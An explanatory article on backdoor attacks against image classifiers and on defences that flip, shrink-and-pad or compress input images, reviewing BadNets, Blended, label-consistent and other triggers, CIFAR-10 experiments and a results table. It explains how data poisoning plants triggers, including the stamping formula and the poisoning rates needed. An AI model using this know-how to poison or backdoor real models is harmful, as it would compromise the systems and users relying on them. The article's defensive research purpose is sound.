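# Geometric and compression transformations against image backdoor triggers

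## What is an image backdoor, and how can altering the image disarm it?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "deer", "truck" or "stop sign". A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the network during training, so that it returns a label the attacker chose (the target label) whenever a particular pattern or change (the trigger) appears in the picture. On pictures without the trigger, the network is about as accurate as one without a backdoor, which makes the attack hard to notice.

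Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. The researchers worried about outsourcing, because training a large network takes so much computing that many users hire a cloud service to do it or download a network somebody else has trained. A careful user will check the network on pictures held back for testing, see the expected accuracy and accept it, missing the backdoor because none of those pictures contains the trigger.

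### Planting the backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning. The attacker takes some of the training images, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target label and mixes them back in with the rest. Whoever trains the network on this set then installs the backdoor, knowingly or not. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping step as

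x' = (1 − α) ⊗ x + α ⊗ t

Here x is the original image, t is an image of the same size that holds the trigger, and ⊗ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The array α has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A pixel keeps its original value where α is 0, takes the trigger's value where α is 1, and is a mix of the two in between. With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 200 under a black part of the trigger drops to 160.

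Suppose an attacker has a 32×32-pixel photograph of a truck. The attacker sets α to 1 in a 3×3 block at the bottom right corner and to 0 everywhere else, and t contains a small black-and-white square in that block, so only nine of the 1,024 pixels change. The attacker labels the result "deer" and does the same to a few thousand other images of trucks, frogs and ships. The relabelled images have almost nothing in common except the square, so the easiest way for the network to fit them during training is to learn that the square means deer. Li and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network (VGG-19) on a set in which a quarter of the images had been altered and relabelled this way. It still classified 91.9% of ordinary test images correctly, but it labelled every image stamped with the square "deer".

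Gu and colleagues compare a backdoored network to two networks side by side, one that recognises objects and one that detects the trigger and can override the first. The attacker can't add a second network because the user has specified the architecture, so poisoned training fits both functions into the same weights.

An attacker can corrupt far less than a quarter of the training set and still succeed. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition systems whose training sets held around 600,000 images. About 50 poisoned images made the attack work more than 90% of the time, and the attacker didn't need to know the network's design or the rest of the data. One of their triggers was a pair of ordinary reading glasses.

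### The attacks and the test images

In the truck example the trigger is static, meaning that it has the same appearance and the same position in training and in use. It is also a patch trigger, confined to a small area. Other attacks spread the trigger over the whole image (a global trigger), and some do not paint anything on at all, so the stamping formula does not describe them. Tests of defences draw on a fairly stable cast:

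- BadNets stamps a small opaque patch, as above.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a picture (a Hello Kitty cartoon is the well-known one) or a random pattern faintly into the image.
- The label-consistent attack, also called the clean-label or consistent attack, poisons only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, explain that it first distorts those images, either with computed perturbations or with a generative model. The object then becomes harder to learn from, and the network leans on the trigger.
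- WaNet bends the image very slightly, as if someone had printed it on a rubber sheet and tugged at it.
- SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), overlays faint sinusoidal stripes and also leaves the labels alone.
- BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels, so that smooth shading turns into tiny steps.
- LF adds a smooth pattern that varies slowly across the image, which is to say one made of low frequencies.
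- FTrojan changes some of the image's frequency components (the fine and coarse waves that add up to the picture) and so leaves no patch to look for.

The name "Blended" can refer to quite different triggers. Li and colleagues mix in the 3×3 square from the BadNets example at 20% strength. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) uses the same strength but blends noise over the whole image, and adds a second version with a cartoon at 10%. The first is a faint patch and the other two are global triggers, so a result against one is weak evidence about the others.

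CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32×32 pixels. GTSRB is a German collection of traffic signs in 43 classes, with sizes from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, which researchers rescale to one small size. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, both in 28×28 greyscale. ImageNet-1K is the standard large collection, with photographs in a thousand classes. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of it, which Yu and colleagues use at 256×256.

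Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain small images, against about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Image size matters more for defences that alter the image than for most others, because cropping four pixels from one side changes a 32-pixel image much more than a 256-pixel one.

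### Three measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the network classifies correctly. When a defence is in place, researchers measure clean accuracy with it running, so the figure reflects any accuracy lost on these images because of the defence. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images from classes other than the target that receive the target label. Poisoned accuracy is the share of triggered images that receive their true label.

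Suppose a defender tests a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier with a defence in front of it, and the target label is "deer". The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class. Without the trigger, the classifier labels 8,800 correctly, so clean accuracy is 88%. The defender then stamps the trigger on the 9,000 images that don't show deer. The classifier labels 180 of these as "deer", 7,200 correctly, and the remaining 1,620 as another wrong class. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore 2%, and poisoned accuracy is 80%.

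The ASR count excludes the deer because a deer labelled "deer" is not a success for the attacker. Papers differ on whether to exclude them from poisoned accuracy too. Yu and colleagues report an ASR of 100% and a poisoned accuracy of 10% for several undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers. Both figures are possible only if stamped images of the target class, a tenth of the test set, count as correct. A defence that does nothing would therefore score 10% poisoned accuracy in their tables.

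The 1,620 images in the example show why poisoned accuracy matters as well as ASR. A low ASR means that the network has stopped giving the attacker's answer, but it may still give another wrong one. If a defence replaced every picture with a plain grey card, the network would give them all the same label. Unless that label happened to be "deer", ASR would be 0%, even though the network could no longer tell the pictures apart.

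Real cases come close to this. Yu and colleagues put ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and pads it back to full size with black, in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier with the whole-image Blended backdoor. ASR fell from 100% to 0.56%, but poisoned accuracy was only 36.85%, so roughly six in ten triggered images got a label that was neither the attacker's nor the right one. Clean accuracy under the same treatment was 59.14%, so the transformation itself caused much of the damage. The further drop on triggered images presumably comes from the noise, which no longer sets off the backdoor but still makes the object harder to recognise. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) reports the same pattern for SIG's stripes, with an ASR of 0.1% under ShrinkPad, a poisoned accuracy of 36.1% and a clean accuracy of 74.2%.

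Whether breaking the attack without recovering the correct label counts as a successful defence depends on what the labels are for. Breaking the attack may be enough for a system that can refuse doubtful images. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where refusing doesn't help, since a car that meets a traffic sign with a malicious sticker on it still has to read the sign. Misreading the sign in some other way is not much better than misreading it the way the attacker wanted.

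### Classifying an altered image

The user defends against the backdoor by giving the network T(x) instead of the original image x, where T is a transformation such as a mirror flip, a small shrink, a blur or JPEG compression. T can be the same every time or partly random, as in ShrinkPad, which places the shrunken image at a random position. The user transforms every image because they can't tell which ones carry a trigger.

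The defence relies on image changes disrupting the trigger more than the object. The network has learned trucks from thousands of photographs, in many positions and sizes, while a static trigger looked the same every time. A truck that is slightly smaller or faces the other way is still recognisable, but the network may no longer react to a square that has been altered in the same way. Li and colleagues found that shifting the square by two or three pixels was enough to reduce ASR from 100% to below 50%. This difference between object and trigger has been observed in experiments but does not always hold, since the trigger can survive the change or the object can become unrecognisable.

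Altering images was a defense against adversarial examples before it was used against backdoors. Adversarial examples are pictures with tiny perturbations calculated to make a network misclassify them, even if it has no backdoor. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) proposed JPEG compression as a remedy and tested it on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. JPEG discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and the perturbations largely consist of such detail. In one of their examples, the network mistook a perturbed stop sign for a speed limit of 100 but classified it correctly after compression. Past a certain point, stronger compression made the results worse again, which they attributed partly to the artifacts that JPEG introduces.

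Li and colleagues applied the idea to static backdoor triggers in 2020. An earlier defence, which they used as a baseline, cleaned each image before it reached the backdoored network by passing it through an autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce normal images. They showed that flipping or shrinking the image, which involves no learning, could work as well or better against several static triggers.

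Defending against backdoors requires a different argument from defending against adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation exploits an existing weakness in the network, and the attacker fits it closely to one picture or one network, so a little blurring can spoil the fit. A backdoor trigger can be as large and crude as the attacker likes, because the network learned to respond to it during training. Removing fine detail may therefore leave the trigger intact, especially if it is something like a thick black-and-white square. This is one reason Li and colleagues preferred transformations that move the image content.

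The natural user is someone who can send pictures to a network and read the answers but can't look inside it, retrain it or examine its training data. Researchers call this the black-box setting, and Li and colleagues had customers of commercial image-recognition services in mind. Most other defences are out of reach for this user. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a software toolbox that implements ten defences, lists what each one requires. Pruning and fine-tuning need the network's weights and a supply of clean images, the autoencoder needs images to train on, and ShrinkPad needs only the ability to query the network.

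It also needs almost no computation. Yu and colleagues timed ShrinkPad at 0.0047 seconds per 256×256 image on a data-centre graphics processor. Learned restorers such as ZIP, which blurs or otherwise degrades the image, and SampDetox, which adds noise to it, then use a diffusion model (a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step) to rebuild the lost detail. In the same test, ZIP took 1.04 seconds per image and SampDetox took 12.2.

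The defence needs no clean data, but a user without labelled images can't measure how much it lowers clean accuracy, and so has to guess how strong to make it. A few hundred trusted images would be enough to measure clean accuracy, but not attack success rate (ASR) or poisoned accuracy, because the user doesn't have the trigger.

Transforming the input does not remove the backdoor, because it leaves the network's weights unchanged. It also does not show the user whether a given picture carried a trigger or whether the network has a backdoor at all. If another application sends pictures to the same network without transforming them, the trigger still works as the attacker planned.

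## Why does a patch trigger fail when it moves a few pixels?

Li and colleagues described a patch trigger by its location and appearance, and changed them one at a time. Location is the position of the bottom right pixel of the smallest box enclosing the patch. Appearance is the colours inside that box and their arrangement.

The set-up matched the truck example, with BadNets on CIFAR-10 and a quarter of the training images poisoned, except that the 3×3 square was black and mid-grey (brightness 0 and 128 on a scale from 0 to 255) instead of black and white. Two networks, VGG-19 and the newer 34-layer ResNet-34, were trained this way and then tested on images with the same square stamped in other places. This was the test in which moving the square two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, brought ASR below 50%.

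In the second test, Li and colleagues left the square where it was and replaced its grey value of 128 with other values between 0 and 255. Darker greys reduced ASR sharply, while lighter ones made no difference. A likely reason is that darker grey pixels stand out less from the black ones, and at 0 the square is plain black with no pattern, whereas brightening the grey pixels strengthens the contrast that the network learned. They don't offer a general rule, because a trigger's appearance can change in many ways and they varied only its brightness.

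Other tests in the same paper suggest that, for the changes a user is likely to make, location matters more than appearance. Altering the whole image's brightness by up to 40%, or its hue, contrast or saturation, left the BadNets trigger with an ASR of 100% on ResNet-34. Random noise strong enough to lower clean accuracy from 94.1% to 36.4% didn't reduce ASR either. The brightness result doesn't contradict the first experiment's result on dimming, because the square in these tests was black and white, and white dimmed by 40% has a brightness of about 153, still lighter than the grey in the first experiment.

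### Why position should not matter

The location result is odd, because convolutional networks look for the same patterns everywhere in an image. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at each position. A filter that responds to a black-and-grey pattern in the corner responds just as strongly to that pattern in the middle. If the pattern moves three pixels to the left, the response moves three pixels to the left. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, writes this property, called shift-equivariance, as

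F(Shift(x)) = Shift(F(x))

where F is the map of filter responses. Many networks, including ResNet-34, then average each filter's responses over the whole image, which discards the information about where they occurred. The output should therefore be the same wherever the pattern is:

F(Shift(x)) = F(x)

This second property, shift-invariance, doesn't hold exactly, mainly because of what happens at the image's borders and when the network shrinks its internal maps. If it did, a network that had learned the square in one corner would give the target label for a square anywhere, and moving the trigger would be useless as a defence.

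### Borders give position away

At the edge of an image, part of the filter extends past the pixels. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, which is called zero padding. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) show in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* how this lets a network detect where something is in the image.

Suppose a filter is five pixels wide and its only non-zero weight is at one end, so that it copies a row of pixels two pixels to the left. A bright dot in the first two pixels falls outside the output, while a dot anywhere further right survives. If the network then takes the largest value in the output, it gets zero for a dot at the left edge and a positive number for any other dot. The result depends on the dot's position even though the filter does the same sum everywhere. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with only one 5×5 filter layer to classify whether an identical patch was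 at the top left or the bottom right of an image, and it was always correct.

The edge of an image can affect a network's responses far from the edge, because each further layer widens the area that influences a single response. In one experiment, 56×56 images were placed at the top left or bottom right of a black canvas, and black borders of increasing width were added around the canvas. A ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart when the border was 128 pixels wide. Every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge in a standard 224×224 ImageNet image, and within 16 in a CIFAR-10 image.

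Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network that can detect position will use it to classify images. They drew a red and a green block on small black images, and the class depended only on which colour was on the left. In the training images, however, one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. A zero-padded network scored 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement and 8.4% on images with the heights swapped, where guessing would give 50%. It had mostly learned the height, although the order of the colours would have worked just as well. With padding that wraps the image around, so that the right edge continues at the left, the network scored 73.7% on both test sets. With zero padding wide enough for every filter weight to reach every pixel, it scored 89.7% on both.

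With a static trigger, the square and its position in the corner both predict the target label perfectly, and no training image shows the square anywhere else. The corner is also unusually distinctive because a 3×3 filter with one pixel of padding covers the corner pixel from only four positions, compared with nine for an interior pixel. The square therefore produces different responses in the corner than in the interior, even in the first layer.

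Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) found in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* that networks trained to recognise ordinary objects also encode position. They froze two networks trained on ImageNet, a VGG and a ResNet, and trained one small layer on top to draw a map that changes steadily from left to right. The map does not depend on the picture, so the small layer needs position information from the frozen network to draw it. The correlation between its output and the correct map was 0.93 for the ResNet and 0.74 for the VGG, against 0.01 when the layer worked from the picture alone. With the ResNet, it was 0.99 even on black images.

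In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trace position information to zero padding and report that networks without padding do not encode it. Kayhan and van Gemert found the opposite for unpadded networks. Of the networks they tested, the unpadded one relied most on vertical position, scoring 100% on the matching test set and 0.2% on the swapped one. Both groups found that zero padding, which VGG and ResNet normally use, lets a network encode position.

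### Shrinking the maps breaks up small patterns

Convolutional networks also shrink their response maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. Zhang gives a one-dimensional example using the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Keeping the larger value in each successive pair gives 0 1 0 1, but if the row is first shifted one place to the left, the result is 1 1 1 1. The next layer receives a different pattern because the shift changed which values were paired.

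The VGG network that Zhang tested on CIFAR-10 halves the resolution of its feature maps five times. After the first halving, only shifts by an even number of pixels leave the pattern intact. After the second, the shift has to be a multiple of four, and after the fifth, a multiple of 32, the width of the whole image. Moving a trigger three pixels therefore changes the pattern at the first halving, and moving it two pixels changes the pattern at the second.

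Zhang wrapped the images around at the edges so that borders played no part. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) does the same and tests CIFAR-10 networks with random shifts of up to three pixels, about the distance that disabled the trigger. Zhang's fix was to blur the feature maps slightly before shrinking them, which made the predictions more consistent. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, as Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry point out in *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023).

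Shrinking does modest damage to whole objects. Zhang's VGG, trained without random shifts, gave two shifted copies of the same picture the same label 88.1% of the time. Shrinking probably damages a nine-pixel patch more than a truck that fills the frame, because it mostly distorts fine detail, but Zhang did not test patches.

Some networks can also learn position through a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each input and so can treat each location in the last feature map differently. The original VGG designs end in three such layers. This probably matters little on CIFAR-10. In Zhang's version of VGG, five halvings reduce a 32×32 image to a single cell, so the last layer has no locations to distinguish.

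None of these experiments on position involved a backdoor. They show that ordinary networks can link a pattern to its position, and that at least some do so when the training data allow it. This would explain why the moved square stops working, and it fits the evidence well, but it is an inference.

### What the network responds to after the change

Li and colleagues also used saliency maps to compare what drives the network's prediction before and after a transformation. These maps mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the score of the predicted label. On a stamped image, the map marked mainly the trigger and hardly showed the object's outline. After they shrank the same image by four pixels and padded it back to full size, the map followed the object's structure instead.

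The second comparison used a method called critical data routing paths. It attaches a non-negative number, or gate, to each channel of the network, a channel being the output of one filter. For a given image x, it then searches for the gates Λ that minimise

L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ Σ |λᵢ|

Here f(x) is the network's normal output, f(x; Λ) is its output with the gates in place, and L measures the difference between them. The sum runs over the gates λᵢ of every layer. The first term keeps the answer the same, while the second, weighted by γ, pushes the gates towards zero. The gates that stay open therefore mark the channels the network needs to produce its answer for this image.

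Li and colleagues took 100 test images from classes other than the target and made three versions of each: clean, stamped with the trigger, and stamped and then shrunk and padded. They compared the gates layer by layer. The clean and shrunk versions used similar channels, while the version that was only stamped differed from both. After shrinking and padding, the network processes the stamped image much as if it had no trigger.

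This agrees with the saliency maps, but neither method isolates position as the cause. Shrinking and padding moves the square but also makes it smaller and smooths its edges, so the comparison doesn't show which change disables the backdoor. The saliency evidence also comes from a small set of example images, and Li and colleagues say only that the pictures "somewhat explain" the behaviour.

### Stamping before or after cropping

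Training on CIFAR-10 routinely includes random cropping. The trainer adds a four-pixel border around each picture and cuts out a random 32×32 window, which shifts the object by up to four pixels in any direction. Li and colleagues cropped the images before stamping the trigger, so the objects appeared in shifted positions during training while the square trigger was always in the same place.

Zhang found that training a VGG network with random shifts raised how often it gave shifted copies of a picture the same label, from 88.1% to 96.6% of the time. In Li and colleagues' experiment, cropping would have taught the network to tolerate movement in objects but not in the trigger. The defence depends on that difference, and adding the trigger after cropping made it as large as possible.

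Whether the trigger is stamped before or after augmentation depends on who trains the network. An attacker who trains it for a client, as in the outsourcing scenario Gu and colleagues warned about, can stamp the trigger after augmentation. But an attacker who only adds poisoned images to a dataset can't, because the victim will crop, and usually flip, images that already carry the trigger.

The usual crop has 81 possible positions, nine horizontally by nine vertically. A 3×3 square in the bottom right corner survives whole in 25 of them (31%), disappears in 32 (40%), and is partly cut off in the rest. If the victim also mirrors half the images, the square stays in its original place once in 162 times on average.

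This should make the backdoor less sensitive to movement, because the network learns the trigger in many positions. But it may also prevent the backdoor from forming, because the network gets far fewer intact examples of the trigger and some images with the attacker's label have no trigger at all.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, each with a 3×3 patch in the lower right corner. Averaged over 100 trials, the attack succeeded 86% of the time when the model was trained without flips and crops, but only 1% of the time when it was trained with them, even though the trigger wasn't moved at test time.

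They also began to normalise the data (rescale the pixel values) in the same test, so the fall can't be attributed to cropping and flipping alone. Normalisation is an unlikely cause, since it barely changed the ordinary accuracy of their networks. More important, the attack was already close to failing. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with 500 poisoned images but only 30% with 300. Replacing the patch with a different 3×3 pattern cut success from 86% to 2%. An attack this fragile could easily fail once cropping spoils two-thirds of its triggers.

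With plenty of poisoned images, the first effect seems to dominate. In a variant of BadNets, Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and padded all the training images, including clean ones, after stamping the trigger, much as a victim's own augmentation would. They again poisoned a quarter of the data, or 12,500 images, and the backdoor kept an ASR of 100% when they flipped or shrank the test images. When they transformed the training images the same way for their label-consistent attack, which had only about 1,250 poisoned images, its ASR on untransformed test images fell from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19. They attribute the drop to the small number of poisoned images, since a trigger that varies more needs more examples.

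The sensitivity to shifts of a few pixels comes largely from training with the trigger in one fixed place. Neither group ran the most direct test, which is to poison a quarter of CIFAR-10 with the ordinary BadNets square, crop and flip the images as usual during training, and then move the square at test time. Until someone does, it's reasonable to expect a heavily poisoned network trained that way to tolerate shifts of a few pixels. If it does, experiments that add the trigger after cropping and flipping would make transformation defences look better than they are against an attacker who heavily poisons the data beforehand.

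### Triggers in front of a camera

When the trigger is a real object, such as a sticker on a sign, its appearance in a photograph varies even if the defender does nothing. Distance changes its size, viewing angle changes its shape and position, and lighting changes its pixel values. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of the 2020 paper, argues that this makes static triggers far less effective in physical settings. Its evidence is a small test with printed photographs.

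The 2020 paper cites two earlier studies for the same claim. One, by Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020), is about backdoors in facial recognition in the physical world. The other, by Schwarzschild and colleagues, offers less support than the citation implies. They tried to imitate a change of viewpoint by mirroring the image that the attacker wanted the network to misclassify, and the success rate fell from 92% to 7% for one attack and from 88% to 40% for another. But both were attacks without a trigger, which try to change the label of a single chosen picture, and they didn't run the test on backdoors.

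The argument from camera movement also assumes that the attacker stamps the same digital square on every training image. If the attacker instead poisons the dataset with real photographs of people wearing a particular pair of glasses, taken from several distances and angles, the trigger already varies during training, and a defender can't count on a small shift or shrink to disable the backdoor.

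## How well do flipping and shrink-and-pad work?

Li and colleagues tested two ways of moving a trigger, a mirror flip and ShrinkPad, on CIFAR-10 classifiers built with VGG-19 and ResNet-34. They attacked each network with BadNets, the label-consistent attack, and the version of Blended that mixes a 3×3 square into the image at 20% strength. All the triggers are small patches, so the results don't show how well the transformations work against a pattern spread over the whole image.

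### The two procedures

Flip reverses every row of pixels. In an image W pixels wide, the pixel in column j moves to column W + 1 − j, so a bottom-right patch in columns 30 to 32 of a 32-pixel-wide image moves to columns 1 to 3 at the bottom left. Flip doesn't change pixel colours, has no parameters, and always gives the same result.

ShrinkPad has one setting, k, which is the number of pixels it takes off each side length. For an image with H rows and W columns, it works as follows:

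1. Shrink the image to H − k rows and W − k columns by bilinear interpolation.
2. Draw a top margin and a left margin at random from the whole numbers 0 to k.
3. Place the small image on a black canvas of H rows and W columns, using those margins.
4. Give the canvas to the classifier.

Bilinear interpolation maps each new pixel to a point in the original image. That point usually falls between pixels, so the method averages the four surrounding pixels, giving nearer ones more weight. The shrunken image can then be placed in (k + 1)² positions within the padded frame. Because k is a fixed number of pixels, ShrinkPad-4 reduces the width of a CIFAR-10 image by an eighth but that of a 224-pixel image by less than 2%.

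The BackdoorBox toolbox includes a ShrinkPad implementation with two parameters, size_map and pad. In their CIFAR-10 example, Li and colleagues set these to 32 and 4 and tell users to choose size_map to suit their images. A comment in the online documentation instead describes size_map as the size to shrink to. With the example's setting, that would leave a 32-pixel image unshrunk. Anyone using the code should check that a few outputs show a smaller picture in a black frame.

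In the same documentation, Li and colleagues call ShrinkPad a defence "against corner-positioned triggers". The original paper claimed more broadly that transformations stop many state-of-the-art attacks. The toolbox also lets users stamp the trigger at any point in the chain of training augmentations, whereas most earlier code stamped it at the end. Researchers could use this to test whether moving the trigger still works as a defence when the victim has cropped and flipped the poisoned images during training.

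### Where the patch lands

ShrinkPad-4 shrinks a 32×32 image to 28×28, so a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner becomes 3 × 28/32 ≈ 2.6 pixels wide.

An image can't contain a fraction of a pixel, so interpolation spreads the 2.6-pixel-wide patch over three columns. Column 28 of the small image is 93% old column 32 and 7% old column 31. Column 27 is 79% old column 31 and 21% old column 30. Column 26 is 64% old column 30, and the rest comes from the photograph next to the patch. If a row of the patch was white, black, white (255, 0, 255) next to a photograph pixel of 120, it becomes roughly 207, 55, 237. The same mixing happens between rows, which lowers the contrast further.

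The patch is still at the bottom right of the small image, but it reaches the corner of the canvas only if both margins are 4. If all margins are equally likely, that happens in 1 of 25 placements (4%). With ShrinkPad-2, it happens in 1 of 9 (11%).

If the backdoor always responded to a patch in exactly the right place and never to one elsewhere, ASR should be a little over 4% under ShrinkPad-4 and a little over 11% under ShrinkPad-2. Li and colleagues measured lower ASR for BadNets under ShrinkPad-4, at 1.6% on VGG-19 and 1.5% on ResNet-34. Under ShrinkPad-2 they measured higher ASR, between 14.9% and 40.8% for BadNets and Blended.

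Near misses can explain the high figures. ShrinkPad-2 puts the patch exactly in the corner in one of nine placements (11%), and within one pixel of it, counting diagonals, in four of the nine, including that one (44%). The measured values all lie between 11% and 44%, as expected if the backdoor sometimes still works when the patch is one pixel off. Results for ShrinkPad-1, which never moves the patch more than one pixel and hardly alters its colours, support this reading. ASR stayed above 90% on VGG-19 for BadNets and Blended, and fell only to 50–58% on ResNet-34.

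The low figures under ShrinkPad-4 are close to what ordinary classification errors would produce. A classifier with 87.6% clean accuracy gets 12.4% of images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 1.4% of the images from other classes would be labeled "deer" even if the backdoor never responded. For ResNet-34, with 91.4% clean accuracy, the same calculation gives about 1.0%. These are rough lower bounds, because classifiers don't spread their errors evenly, but they account for most of the measured 1.6% and 1.5%. Even when the patch returns to its corner, it usually seems to fail after losing an eighth of its width and some of its contrast.

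Flipping always moves the patch 29 columns, so it never leaves the patch close to its original position. With flipping, the ASR of BadNets was 1.1% on VGG-19 and 0.8% on ResNet-34, against floors of 1.0% and 0.7%, so the flipped trigger had practically no effect in these tests.

### Results for all three attacks

The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, as Li and colleagues report them. They used the last three defences for comparison.

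| Defence | BadNets, VGG-19 | BadNets, ResNet-34 | Blended, VGG-19 | Blended, ResNet-34 | Label-consistent, VGG-19 | Label-consistent, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 / 100 | 94.1 / 100 | 91.5 / 100 | 93.1 / 100 | 91.3 / 95.6 | 93.1 / 98.7 |
| Flip | 91.0 / 1.1 | 93.6 / 0.8 | 91.1 / 0.9 | 92.8 / 0.8 | 90.5 / 95.7 | 92.3 / 98.8 |
| ShrinkPad-1 | 88.1 / 91.8 | 90.9 / 58.1 | 88.0 / 94.8 | 90.4 / 50.0 | 88.0 / 93.2 | 90.8 / 64.0 |
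| ShrinkPad-2 | 88.7 / 22.7 | 92.1 / 14.9 | 88.6 / 40.8 | 90.9 / 18.2 | 88.1 / 67.1 | 90.5 / 24.2 |
| ShrinkPad-3 | 88.7 / 2.6 | 90.7 / 6.5 | 88.2 / 10.1 | 90.7 / 6.5 | 88.2 / 19.8 | 90.3 / 11.1 |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 87.6 / 1.6 | 91.4 / 1.5 | 88.3 / 1.8 | 90.6 / 1.8 | 87.5 / 3.7 | 89.9 / 4.8 |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.3 / 0.7 | 92.1 / 0 | 83.6 / 0.2 | 91.9 / 0.3 | 72.6 / 0.1 | 92.0 / 18.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 83.3 / 0.6 | 91.4 / 0.7 | 90.6 / 0.4 | 91.4 / 0.5 | 86.4 / 0.7 | 91.2 / 1.4 |
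| Autoencoder | 86.4 / 2.1 | 87.5 / 2.7 | 86.0 / 1.7 | 87.2 / 1.9 | 85.4 / 2.3 | 88.4 / 2.1 |

Flip lowers clean accuracy by less than one point in every case and stops both BadNets and Blended, but it does nothing against the label-consistent attack. ShrinkPad-4 lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 points and brings ASR below 5% in all six cases. Other groups later found much lower clean accuracy for ShrinkPad, including 59% on CIFAR-10 in tests by Yu and colleagues, so the drops reported here may be smaller than is typical.

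ASR falls steeply as k rises, but clean accuracy hardly depends on k, and even ShrinkPad-1 lowers it about as much as ShrinkPad-4. Interpolation is a likely cause. When 32 pixels become 31, new pixels near the edges are almost exact copies of old ones, while those in the middle are an even mix of their neighbours. ShrinkPad-1 therefore blurs the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, and leaves a corner patch nearly intact. These results give no reason to choose a small k for images of this size.

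Random cropping during training probably limited the drop in clean accuracy, because it had already exposed these networks to objects shifted about as far as ShrinkPad-4 shifts them. A classifier trained without such crops might lose more accuracy.

The paper doesn't report poisoned accuracy, which is how often a triggered truck is still classified as a truck. A nine-pixel patch probably reduces it only modestly, because most of the object remains visible. The study's saliency and routing comparisons also suggest that the network uses the object again once the patch has moved.

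### Compared with defences that need more access

Li and colleagues chose Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and an autoencoder to represent three approaches. Fine-Pruning removes the part of the network presumed to hold the backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches for a change that would make the network give any image a particular label. It repeats this search for every label to reconstruct the trigger, then repairs the network. The autoencoder, like Flip and ShrinkPad, changes the image and does not modify the classifier.

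ShrinkPad-4 had higher clean accuracy than the autoencoder in all six cases, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. Its ASR was lower in three cases and higher in the other three, including both label-consistent ones. In the 2021 workshop version, Li and colleagues say their method has higher clean accuracy and lower ASR "in general". For ShrinkPad-4, the table supports the claim about clean accuracy but not the one about ASR.

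Neural Cleanse had an ASR of 0.4% to 1.4%, lower than ShrinkPad-4 in all six cases. Its clean accuracy was higher than ShrinkPad-4's in three cases, lower in two and the same in one. Fine-Pruning worked almost perfectly against BadNets on both networks, but against the label-consistent attack it cut VGG-19's clean accuracy from 91.3% to 72.6% and left ASR at 18.9% on ResNet-34.

The Fine-Pruning figures need some caution because they come from pruning alone. The published method also fine-tunes the pruned network, training the remaining weights a little further on clean images. Li and colleagues left out this step because they found that even one pass through the data could reactivate the backdoor. Fine-tuning normally recovers some of the accuracy lost to pruning, so the 72.6% may understate the accuracy a user would get. Fine-Pruning's ASR, however, may look better than it would with fine-tuning.

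For a user with full access to the network, these results give little reason to prefer ShrinkPad over Neural Cleanse on quality alone. The defenses differ in what they need and how long they take. On one GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card, Fine-Pruning took about 400 seconds for VGG-19 and 600 for ResNet-34, while Neural Cleanse took about 30,000 seconds (8 hours) and 80,000 seconds (22 hours). The autoencoder needed about 2,000 seconds of training. An earlier version of the paper gave that time as 2 seconds, which is hard to believe for 100 passes through the training data.

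Flip and ShrinkPad are listed at about zero because they need no training. The comparison counts one-time training but leaves out the computation needed to transform every image while the classifier is in use. That computation is tiny, though, and an autoencoder also has to process every image.

### Why flipping fails against a symmetric trigger

With flipping, the label-consistent attack had an ASR of 95.7% on VGG-19 and 98.8% on ResNet-34, each 0.1 points higher than without a defence. Li and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's symmetry.

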